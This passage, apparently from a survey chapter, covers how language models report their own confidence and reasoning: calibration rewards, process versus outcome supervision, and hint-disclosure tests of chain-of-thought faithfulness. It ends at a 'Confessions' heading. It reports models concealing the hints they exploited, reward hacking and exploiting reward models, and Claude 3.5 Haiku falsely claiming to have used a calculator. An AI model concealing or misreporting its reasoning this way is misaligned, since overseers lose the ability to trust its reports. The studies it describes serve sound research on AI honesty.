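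The usual measure of success is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model, on either HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, or maths problems. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs from HotpotQA so that the model often lacked the information it needed. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used the newer Qwen3-8B on five sets of maths problems, and compared RLCR with a method of their own, DCPO. The calibration errors were:

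| Test | Before training | Correctness reward only | With a calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, after training on HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths (Damani and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths (Ma and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.14 (RLCR), 0.13 (DCPO) |

Correctness rewards lower calibration error in three of the four rows, but this doesn't show that the model learned which of its answers are right. An overconfident model's calibration error falls whenever it gets more answers right. A better test is how often the model states higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, this score fell from 0.61 to 0.53 under correctness rewards and rose to 0.75 under RLCR. On HotpotQA, it fell from 0.54 to 0.50 under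 correctness rewards and rose to 0.69 under RLCR.

A model can also reduce its calibration error by learning its average success rate. If it is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, its calibration error is zero, but the number doesn't show which answers to trust. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured this in an agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. Training cut the agent's mean confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the reward, while its success rate per step was only 0.057. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore came from learning that it usually fails. The agent also got somewhat better at telling success from failure. Among the tenth of early steps where it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, and training that rewarded only the output format produced no such gain.

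Researchers disagree about whether improving calibration reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 62.1% under RLCR and 63.0% under correctness rewards. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model, because changes that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence. In their tests, RLCR cut accuracy on one set of competition problems from 40.0% to 32.8%, but the average difference across all five sets was about one percentage point when both models had to state their confidence. DCPO avoids the conflict by rewarding the reasoning only for correctness and the confidence number only for calibration. Its average accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 56.5% for RLCR.

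Even after such training, stated confidence is a crude measure. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), it clusters on a few values that both right and wrong answers receive, even in models trained with RLCR or DCPO, although Ma and colleagues had reported a balanced spread of values for DCPO. The clustering may occur because the model learns only from confidence values it already produces, a limitation that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. For example, a model that never outputs 40% is never rewarded for doing so. Damani and colleagues found that their trained model could still give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

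### Confidence and privileged access

Calibration training may mostly help a model put an existing signal into words. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) takes this view because training left a smoother progression from low to high confidence in the activations at the point where the model states its confidence. That pattern fits the claim but does not prove that the signal existed before training.

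Accurate confidence does not require privileged access either. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier, built on the same base model, to predict which of the correctness-trained model's answers were right from the questions and solutions. On maths, it separated right from wrong answers better than the RLCR model's own confidence did (0.78 against 0.67), though an RLCR model first trained on examples of uncertainty analysis equalled it. When the models were trained on HotpotQA and tested on other datasets, the RLCR model did better (0.68 against at most 0.60). The classifier and the RLCR model judged different sets of answers, so the comparison shows only that a separate classifier can sometimes do about as well.

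The RLCR model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it gives its confidence score, and it may base that score partly on rereading its own solution. Without the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.34 of a model that was trained for correctness and wrote an analysis.

### Knowing the answer and knowing the method

A model can know how likely its answer is to be right without knowing how it reached the answer. If two methods succeed equally often, the confidence that scores best is the same for both, so RLCR doesn't reward the model for telling them apart. Claude 3.5 Haiku could be justified in being certain that 36 plus 59 is 95 and still wrongly say that it carried the 1.

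The same applies to written analysis of uncertainty. A model might write that it is unsure because a paragraph is missing, and then state a well-calibrated 40%. The reward depends on the 40%, but not on whether the missing paragraph lowered the model's confidence.

Asked about Michael Batkin, Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure by that name. A person might say this after looking him up, but the model had not searched any records. In the researchers' account, the model refuses by default, and nothing suppressed that refusal because the name was unfamiliar. The wording may be only a polite formula learned in fine-tuning. The model was right not to name a sport, but a user who took its explanation literally would think it had looked for him.

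## Rewarding steps and results instead of copying solutions

A labeller who writes out a solution passes on her method as well as her knowledge, and the method may not suit the model. Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in his review of 2025. He wrote that models trained on checkable results had learned to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back when an approach failed. He thought developers would have struggled to teach this with written examples, because it isn't clear how a language model should best reason or recover from a mistake. The model "has to find what works for it" by trial and error. Elsewhere he gives reasons to expect models to differ from people: they run on different hardware, learn by a different algorithm and train towards different objectives.

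Jason Wei, another AI researcher, makes a similar argument in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*. He thinks imitation is useful until a model can sometimes succeed on its own, and that the model should then learn from its own attempts because its strengths differ from people's.

The argument matters for self-report because written reasoning is often the fullest account a model gives of how it solved a problem.

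### How outcome reward trained DeepSeek-R1

Karpathy's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), begins with an experimental version called R1-Zero. The researchers gave a base model problems in maths, coding and logic without first fine-tuning it on examples. They rewarded it for a right answer or for code that passed its tests. They gave equal weight to a second reward, for putting the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

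The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the training formula compared each attempt's reward, rᵢ, with those of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and all 16 use the tags correctly. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so A is about 1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. It therefore reinforces a false statement in a right attempt as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

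On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the human average. Its replies grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. The researchers counted ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. While solving an equation with nested square roots, one intermediate version stopped and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started the problem again.

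The word counts are weaker evidence than the exam scores. Longer replies contain more words of every kind, so part of the rise may only reflect length. "Wait" was rare until about step 4,000 and became much more common after step 8,000, which the researchers take as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But at step 8,200 they also doubled the maximum reply length, and both length and accuracy jumped, so the higher limit may explain some of the change. The reward depended on the solution of the equation, not on whether the model had the sudden insight that the "aha moment" seems to report.

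R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. Then, during reinforcement learning, they also rewarded the model for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward left maths performance about the same and slightly reduced coding performance. The effect was small, but it fits Karpathy's view that the text most useful to a model differs slightly from the text people would choose.

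DeepSeek also shaped the style of reasoning on questions outside maths and code. It asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone, and reasoning that starts from what the user needs. When DeepSeek-R1 begins its reasoning about a poem by writing that it needs to help the user, that opening partly reflects the style DeepSeek asked for.

### Where the strategies came from

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the excitement about the "aha moment" was overdone. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, he argued that basic problem-solving strategies appear throughout the training data, so a model that has to think in words and is rewarded for right answers will naturally arrive at them. People often write "wait, that's wrong" in forum threads and worked solutions.

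DeepSeek's own paper supports him. An appendix says that the base model's training text contained a great deal of maths and code, and so a significant volume of written reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to the researchers, this exposure lets the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones. This works only if some of the sampled solutions are good. R1-Zero already answered 15.6% of the exam questions correctly before reinforcement learning, so there were correct attempts to reward.

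The same appendix also supports Karpathy. According to it, human-written solutions make poor targets because they often leave out reflection and verification. A textbook, for example, prints the proof that worked and omits the failed attempts. Both views can be right, because people had written down all the techniques somewhere, but labellers' polished solutions may not have shown a model when or how often to use them.

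The evidence does not establish the stronger claim that a model's best strategies are unique to it. After learning to imitate a few thousand examples, and before any reinforcement learning, an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.0% on the same exam, well below R1-Zero's 77.9% but far above the base model's score. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%. DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models from other companies on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning that the larger model had produced, and the smaller models improved on their original versions. Copying another model's reasoning should have helped less if each model had to find its own way of reasoning.

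Mowshowitz also observed that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning felt "very human", but this is weak evidence against Karpathy because R1 had been fine-tuned for a human-like style. R1-Zero would be a fairer test. An even better test would compare R1-Zero with the same base model fine-tuned on human-written solutions that include all the false starts, but DeepSeek didn't run that comparison.

### Marking every step

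Outcome reward gives every step in an attempt the same reward, so a solution with two errors that cancel out is rewarded as much as a sound one. Process supervision addresses this by evaluating each step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model takes a question and a complete solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model takes the question and the solution up to a given step and estimates the probability that this step is correct.

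The best-known human labels come from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 to write each step of a solution on its own line, then asked people to label the steps. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and made progress towards the solution. They marked it neutral if it met every condition except progress, and negative otherwise. For nearly all the data, they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to the answer.

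The researchers then trained a process reward model to predict the label at the end of each step. To score a solution, they multiplied the step probabilities together, counting neutral steps as positive. Take a problem from their labelling interface: the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator, x? Here are two solutions, with invented probabilities:

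| Solution A | Probability | Solution B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.99 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.99 |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 |
| 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.95 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.05 |
| x = 14 | 0.97 | x = 7 | 0.90 |
| **Product** | **0.89** | **Product** | **0.04** |

Solution B does not double the 7. Its last step follows correctly from the one before, and the average of its four probabilities is still 0.73, but the single bad step lowers their product to 0.04. But multiplication also penalises length. Four steps at 0.98 give 0.92, while thirty give only 0.55, even if all thirty are right.

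### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school maths. It measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often the reasoning contained a mistake (trace error). Both kinds of feedback led to similar final-answer error, and outcome feedback needed fewer labels. However, low trace error required process feedback or something that approximated it. Trace error would matter to a teacher who wants to show pupils the working, but perhaps not to someone who can quickly check the answer.

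Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model and harder problems, and collected far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly showed labellers solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 14.2% of solutions in the full collection ended correctly, but 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct. Outcome labels would have marked most of those solutions as wrong without locating the errors.

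They did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. Instead, it generated many solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose one. With the process reward model choosing, 78.2% of the choices on 500 held-out competition problems had the right final answer. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, each method chose from 100 solutions per question:

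| Method of choosing | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 61.3% |

The two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical sets. Process supervision again did better at every amount of data they tested, though this time the large process reward model labeled the steps instead of people. Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato and colleagues found no difference in final answers because they used too little process supervision for the advantage to appear.

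These results show that step labels help a reward model recognise a good solution. Neither reward model was trained on evidence of how the model that wrote the solutions had produced them.

### What replaced human step labels

Marking hundreds of thousands of steps by hand is expensive, and it gets harder as the problems become too difficult for the people marking them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes several alternatives. Some researchers construct the labels automatically. Others train step judges with formal verification tools, which check logic mechanically. When a model acts as an agent, such as by using software, it may be unclear whether a single action is correct, so researchers estimate the action's value from what happens later.

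This kind of estimate measures how often the model reaches the right answer from a given step, rather than whether a person approves of the step. If the model continues from a step 16 times and reaches the right answer 12 times, the step gets a value of 0.75. The value can therefore be high for a wrong step that the model usually repairs, or low for a correct step that it can't build on. The label describes what works for the model, to use Karpathy's terms, but it still doesn't describe what the model did internally.

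*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on the scores of a learned step judge, or process reward model, can exploit systematic errors in those scores, so that the score rises while the reasoning doesn't improve. For this reason, DeepSeek used no learned reward model, for steps or for outcomes, on R1-Zero's reasoning tasks. It saw the same problem with a reward model for helpfulness, whose reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. Process reward models may also fail on harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites work in which existing ones generalised poorly beyond two standard sets of maths problems, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

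*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces a learned judge with fixed checks on each step of a program. This removes the need for step labels, but only for steps that software can check.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to outcome rewards. A model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts and predicts whether the solution is right, and the reward depends only on that prediction. The paper reports that the model also gets better at judging individual steps. Its explanation is that the thoughts have to contain information about which steps are correct if the validity of the steps determines the outcome and the model needs its written thoughts to predict that outcome. The second condition is harder to meet, because a model that can recognise a wrong solution within a single forward pass could write almost anything beforehand and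 still earn the reward.

### A prover that grades its own proofs

Outcome reward doesn't work for proofs, which usually have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on final answers often accepted invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. They set out to train a model that could both write proofs and assess them.

They first trained a verifier to score proofs. Mathematicians gave each sample proof a score, s, of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and gave its own score, s′, earning a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|. But it could earn the full reward for correctly scoring a proof 0 even if it cited an error that wasn't there.

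That is the same gap as in the addition example, where a right answer came with a false account of the method. Here, however, a reader can check the proof for the cited error. Shao and colleagues trained a second judge, a meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier cited existed and justified its score. They multiplied the meta-verifier's rating into the verifier's reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. Both the reward and this quality measurement relied on the meta-verifier, so an independent check by mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

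Next came the generator, the model that writes the proofs. When the researchers asked it to prove something and assess the proof in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts. If the reply has the required format, the reward is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the written assessment. If m = 1, the rewards work out as follows:

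| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator with a hopeless proof does best to admit it, but it earns much more by repairing the proof first.

The self-assigned score is not a calibrated confidence, though. Suppose the verifier has a 70% chance of giving the proof 1 and a 30% chance of giving it 0. With m fixed, a self-score of 1 earns an average of 0.7 on the accuracy term, 0.5 earns 0.5, and 0 earns 0.3, so the generator does best by giving itself full marks. Under the squared penalty that Damani and colleagues used, the best self-score would have been 0.7.

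The model fully solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score that year was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. These results took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, with 64 analyses of each, and refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

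In a separate test on Olympiad shortlist problems, the researchers ran 32 attempts per problem and had the generator pick the best one using its own scores. Its picks scored clearly higher than the average attempt. On problems it didn't solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. But the verifier used in training also judged the shortlist test, and the researchers didn't compare the generator with one trained without the self-assessment reward. The contest results therefore show that the proofs are good, but not how much the self-assessment contributed.

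### Whether self-grading needs self-knowledge

Shao and colleagues write that their generator can use "self-awareness" to improve its reasoning. After training, its assessments of its own work seem fairly accurate, but it can make them from the written text alone. The verifier applies the same marking scheme to a proof regardless of who wrote it.

Before the self-assessment training, the verifier judged proofs better than the generator that wrote them. It found flaws from the text that the generator missed, even though the generator also had any traces that writing the proof had left in its activations. Training then rewarded the generator for agreeing with the verifier. Internal evidence that it had skipped a case could help only if the verifier would also detect the missing case.

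An experimenter could test for privileged access by having the generator judge its own proofs and another model's, matched for quality and style, and comparing its accuracy on each. If it did equally well on both, ordinary proofreading would explain its success. Shao and colleagues did not report such a test, and their aim of producing better proofs doesn't depend on the result.

Proofreading is still a valuable skill, because a user is much better off with a flawed proof and an accurate list of its flaws than with a false assurance that the proof is correct. In the last two rounds of training, automated labels entirely replaced the mathematicians' scores. A proof got a low score if enough analyses found a problem that the meta-verifier confirmed, and full marks if no analysis found a legitimate problem. The automated labels still assessed the proof, as the mathematicians' scores had.

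### What a good mark certifies

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it rewards the reasoning itself. They also argue that it makes reasoning easier to interpret because it encourages a model to follow a process that people endorse. However, the reward depends only on the written steps, and none of the criteria for a positive step (correct, reasonable, easy to verify, making progress) concerns what the network computed.

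Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku had written "6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; the sum is 95". A careful labeller would rightly mark every step positive, because the arithmetic is correct. Training on her marks would make this text more probable whether or not the network used the carry. If the network had already computed 95 by estimating the size and looking up the last digit, her marks would reinforce a false account of how it computed the answer. Her marks could also penalize a true account if she found "the answer is somewhere near 92" too vague.

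Unlike an explanation written afterwards, steps written before an answer can influence it. Experimenters can test whether they do in a particular case by changing the text or the prompt. Step labels can't show this, because the same labels would fit a model that relied on every line and one that ignored them all.

Outcome reward doesn't require the text to describe the model accurately either. It favours text that helps the model reach right answers. On hard problems, that may include intermediate results that the model can't work out in a single pass. Writing "Wait" may also improve a solution simply because a second attempt tends to follow it, even if the model hadn't detected a mistake.

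## Whether models admit to the hints they used

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, an experimenter can change one thing in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the change to the prompt. In most of these experiments, the change is an added hint that points to one of the options in a multiple-choice question.

### How the test works

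Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day: (A) Mars, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn or (D) Neptune. Without a hint, the model answers B, which is right. The experimenter asks again, adding that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is C. This time the model answers C, and its reasoning discusses how fast Saturn spins but not the professor. If the professor's opinion changed the answer, the reasoning has left out a cause. The experimenter repeats this for many questions and calculates

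disclosure rate = (answers the hint changed, where the reasoning says so) / (answers the hint changed).

The hint usually points to a wrong option, so the model is unlikely to choose that option without the hint. The calculation excludes questions where the model kept its original answer, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Some answers would have changed anyway, because models often answer the same question differently on different tries. The changes to the other wrong options give an estimate of how many. Suppose a model answers B on 1,000 questions, and when given a hint pointing to C, it changes to C on 200 of them and to A or D on 40. If a chance change is equally likely to land on any of the three other options, about 20 of the changes to C were also due to chance, which leaves about 180 that the hint caused. If the reasoning discloses the hint in 54 cases, the disclosure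 rate is 54/180 = 30%, compared with 27% before the correction. This assumes that the model didn't disclose the hint in any of the 20 chance cases, and that the hint doesn't affect how often the model changes to A or D.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, guard against chance differently, by asking the same question twice with hints that point to different options. They count the model as influenced only if its answer follows the hint both times.

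### Disclosure rates from 2023 to 2026

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and two colleagues. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer credited to an authority. These features systematically influenced models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

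The models in that study had not gone through the long reinforcement learning used to train today's reasoning models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models did, even after accounting for false positives. It suggested that rewards based on fixed rules encourage faithful reasoning.

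Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results from testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint on academic multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude disclosed the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

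The Anthropic researchers also found that additional outcome-based reinforcement learning improved disclosure modestly at first, but the improvement then levelled off. When the training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but disclosed them less than 2% of the time. A model gets no extra reward in such training for saying why it picked the hinted option.

In 2026, Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. Five of the categories added text to the prompt, and in 29,880 attempts with those five, the models changed to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint rather than merely mentioning it. The overall disclosure rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly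 related to model size.

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more open. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, for which Anthropic had reported 39%. Young thinks the likely causes of the difference are more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possibly an updated version of the model. Comparisons within Young's study are more reliable, and there the newer DeepSeek model disclosed hints more often than DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did so more often than its predecessor QwQ-32B (68.3% against 56.3%).

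The rate also depends on who does the counting. Young's second method searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor" and counted any match as disclosure. Only if it found none did a panel of three other models decide. The two methods compare as follows:

| What the hint tells the model | Claude as judge | Keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
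| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models almost always mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that they admitted relying on the professor only about half the time. The sixth kind of hint moved the target answer to position A and added no text. It influenced only 186 answers, so Young left it out of this comparison.

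*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) applies a stricter standard for the same reason. It requires the reasoning to state a commitment to act on the cue. A model can write once that the user mentioned an option, then recommend that option without recording a decision to follow the user. Most earlier tests would count this reasoning as faithful. The 15 models tested stated a commitment more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it was in a software tool's output, and more often when the cue was explicit. A model working as an agent reads a lot of tool output, so the rates from ordinary question-and-answer tests may be too favourable for agents.

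Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that, on naturally worded prompts, models justified answers that came from systematic biases without mentioning those biases, and used plainly illogical shortcuts to simplify problems. Reasoning models did so less than others. Such cases are harder to count because the experimenter has to find the bias before checking whether the model disclosed it.

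### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating a model's failure to mention a hint as proof that its reasoning is unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so any description a few sentences long must leave things out. They tested three small open models with three kinds of hint. The usual test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful in every condition.

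They then checked whether this reasoning had affected the answer. In one test, they replaced all of it with three dots. In many conditions this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one condition in 60%. In another, they separated two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(prompt, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions,

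direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning),

indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning),

where "hinted reasoning" is the text the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% to begin with. If it rises to 30% when the experimenter adds the hint but keeps the original reasoning, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If it rises to 35% when the experimenter removes the hint but keeps the reasoning it led to, the indirect effect is 25 points. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three models, even where the reasoning didn't disclose the hint.

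So the written reasoning sometimes helped to cause the answer, rather than being made up after the model had settled on one. In the planet example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write mostly about Saturn, and that text might then lead it to answer C. The text would still be a poor account of why the model answered C, because a reader would conclude that it chose Saturn on astronomical grounds and would expect the same answer without the professor's opinion.

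Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each hinted question. They argue that if a model sometimes discloses the hint, its silence at other times looks more like compression than a failure to represent its reasoning. For the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had a close to 90% chance of disclosing the hint in at least one of 16 responses. The chance was below 50% for the two Llama models.

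This is weaker evidence than it appears. If a model disclosed the hint in 13% of responses to every question, at least one of 16 responses would disclose it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but someone who read a single response would usually learn nothing about the hint. The model that judged the responses was also unreliable. Only 36% of the responses it marked as disclosing the hint did so by the researchers' own reading, and more samples give it more chances to make a mistake. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their tests of whether the reasoning mattered, using only reasoning without hint words, and the conclusions held, but that check doesn't cover the repeated sampling.

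The results differed between kinds of hint. When a black square marked the suggested answer, or data tags contained it, drawing more samples hardly raised the chance that the three small models would disclose the hint. Zaman and Srivastava take the difference as evidence that disclosure doesn't depend only on chance. But a very low rate of disclosure would also produce little improvement. If a model disclosed the hint in one response in a thousand, 16 samples would include a disclosure less than 2% of the time.

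### Three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku

Counting how often models mention the hints they used shows that the written reasoning left out a cause of the answer, but not what the network did instead. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the network in three cases, with the same method they had used to study how it adds 36 and 59.

In the first case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer problem. It wrote that it was working out the root, and the attribution graph showed that it did so using features for the square root of 64.

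In the second, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing. They add that it could have used statistical knowledge to guess, for example that cosines of random numbers are most often close to 1 or −1.

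The third case used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed that the model combined the user's 4 with the 5 to get 4/5 = 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. (The true value, in radians, is about 0.755.) The model had worked backward from the user's answer, although its written reasoning started with the cosine.

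Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, and each change moved the model away from 0.8. They also varied the user's answer. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning always ended at the number the user suggested, but in the square-root problem it kept to the correct result, with some second-guessing. Varying the user's answer requires no access to the network's internals, and it is close to Turpin and colleagues' two-hint test.

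The square-root case shows that the model can write reasoning that matches its computation when it has a method it can carry out. In the other two cases it had no such method, and it wrote what a person with a calculator or a table of cosines might have written. The researchers chose these artificial examples already suspecting what they would find, so the three cases don't show how common each kind of reasoning is. Their method also can't explain why the model drew on the user's answer, because it doesn't trace how attention patterns form.

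### Training models to mention hints

Developers could train a model to ignore hints or to say when it has used one. Turpin and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that almost never disclosed the hints it used.

To build the training examples, they found questions where a hint had changed the model's answer but the model hadn't said so. Claude Sonnet 4 then lightly edited the reasoning the model had written without the hint, so that it ended at the hinted answer and gave the hint as the reason. When a hint hadn't changed the answer, the training text didn't mention the hint. They used two kinds of hint for training and kept five others for testing.

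For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model on reasoning written without hints, to make it less sensitive to them. All the models then went through reinforcement learning with a flawed reward that paid for the hinted wrong answer whenever there was a hint. By the end, every version followed the hints at least 99% of the time. On the five kinds of hint kept for testing, the results were:

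| Preparation | Disclosure rate before → after reinforcement learning | Undisclosed hint use, as a share of all responses, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Trained to mention hints | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |
| Trained to ignore hints | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |

Training the model to ignore hints worked best until using hints increased the reward. After that it did worst, because the model went back to using hints but still wrote as if it hadn't seen them. The model trained to mention hints disclosed them much more often after reinforcement learning, although disclosure wasn't rewarded. This is probably because its responses that mentioned the hint also tended to choose the hinted answer, so training made both more likely.

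A model can get a perfect disclosure rate by saying it used a hint every time, so false admissions matter too. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained to mention hints was right to say nothing in 97% of cases where a hint of an unfamiliar kind had not affected its answer. Its average accuracy over influenced and uninfluenced cases was 68%, where 50% is chance. This rose to 77% during reinforcement learning but later fell to 57%, as the model began to mention a hint almost every time. That policy was sensible in an environment where the model nearly always used the hint, but it would be a bad policy in ordinary use.

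Some admissions were hard to classify. The model sometimes wrote that it was biased towards an option it had considered early on, even when the question had no planted hint. Turpin and colleagues leave open whether the model invented this bias or was reporting a real effect of the order of the options.

The experimenters had measured that the hint changed the answer, but Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the sentence in the training text explaining how. The edited text might say that the model had weighed an option on its merits and then deferred to the professor, when the network may have favoured the professor's answer from the start. Training on such text can teach a model to name a cause correctly while imitating someone else's account of how the cause worked.

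Developers also need to be careful about how they use these admissions afterwards, because rewarding a model for how its written reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative. If they penalise every admission, the model may keep using hints but stop admitting it.

### Confessions

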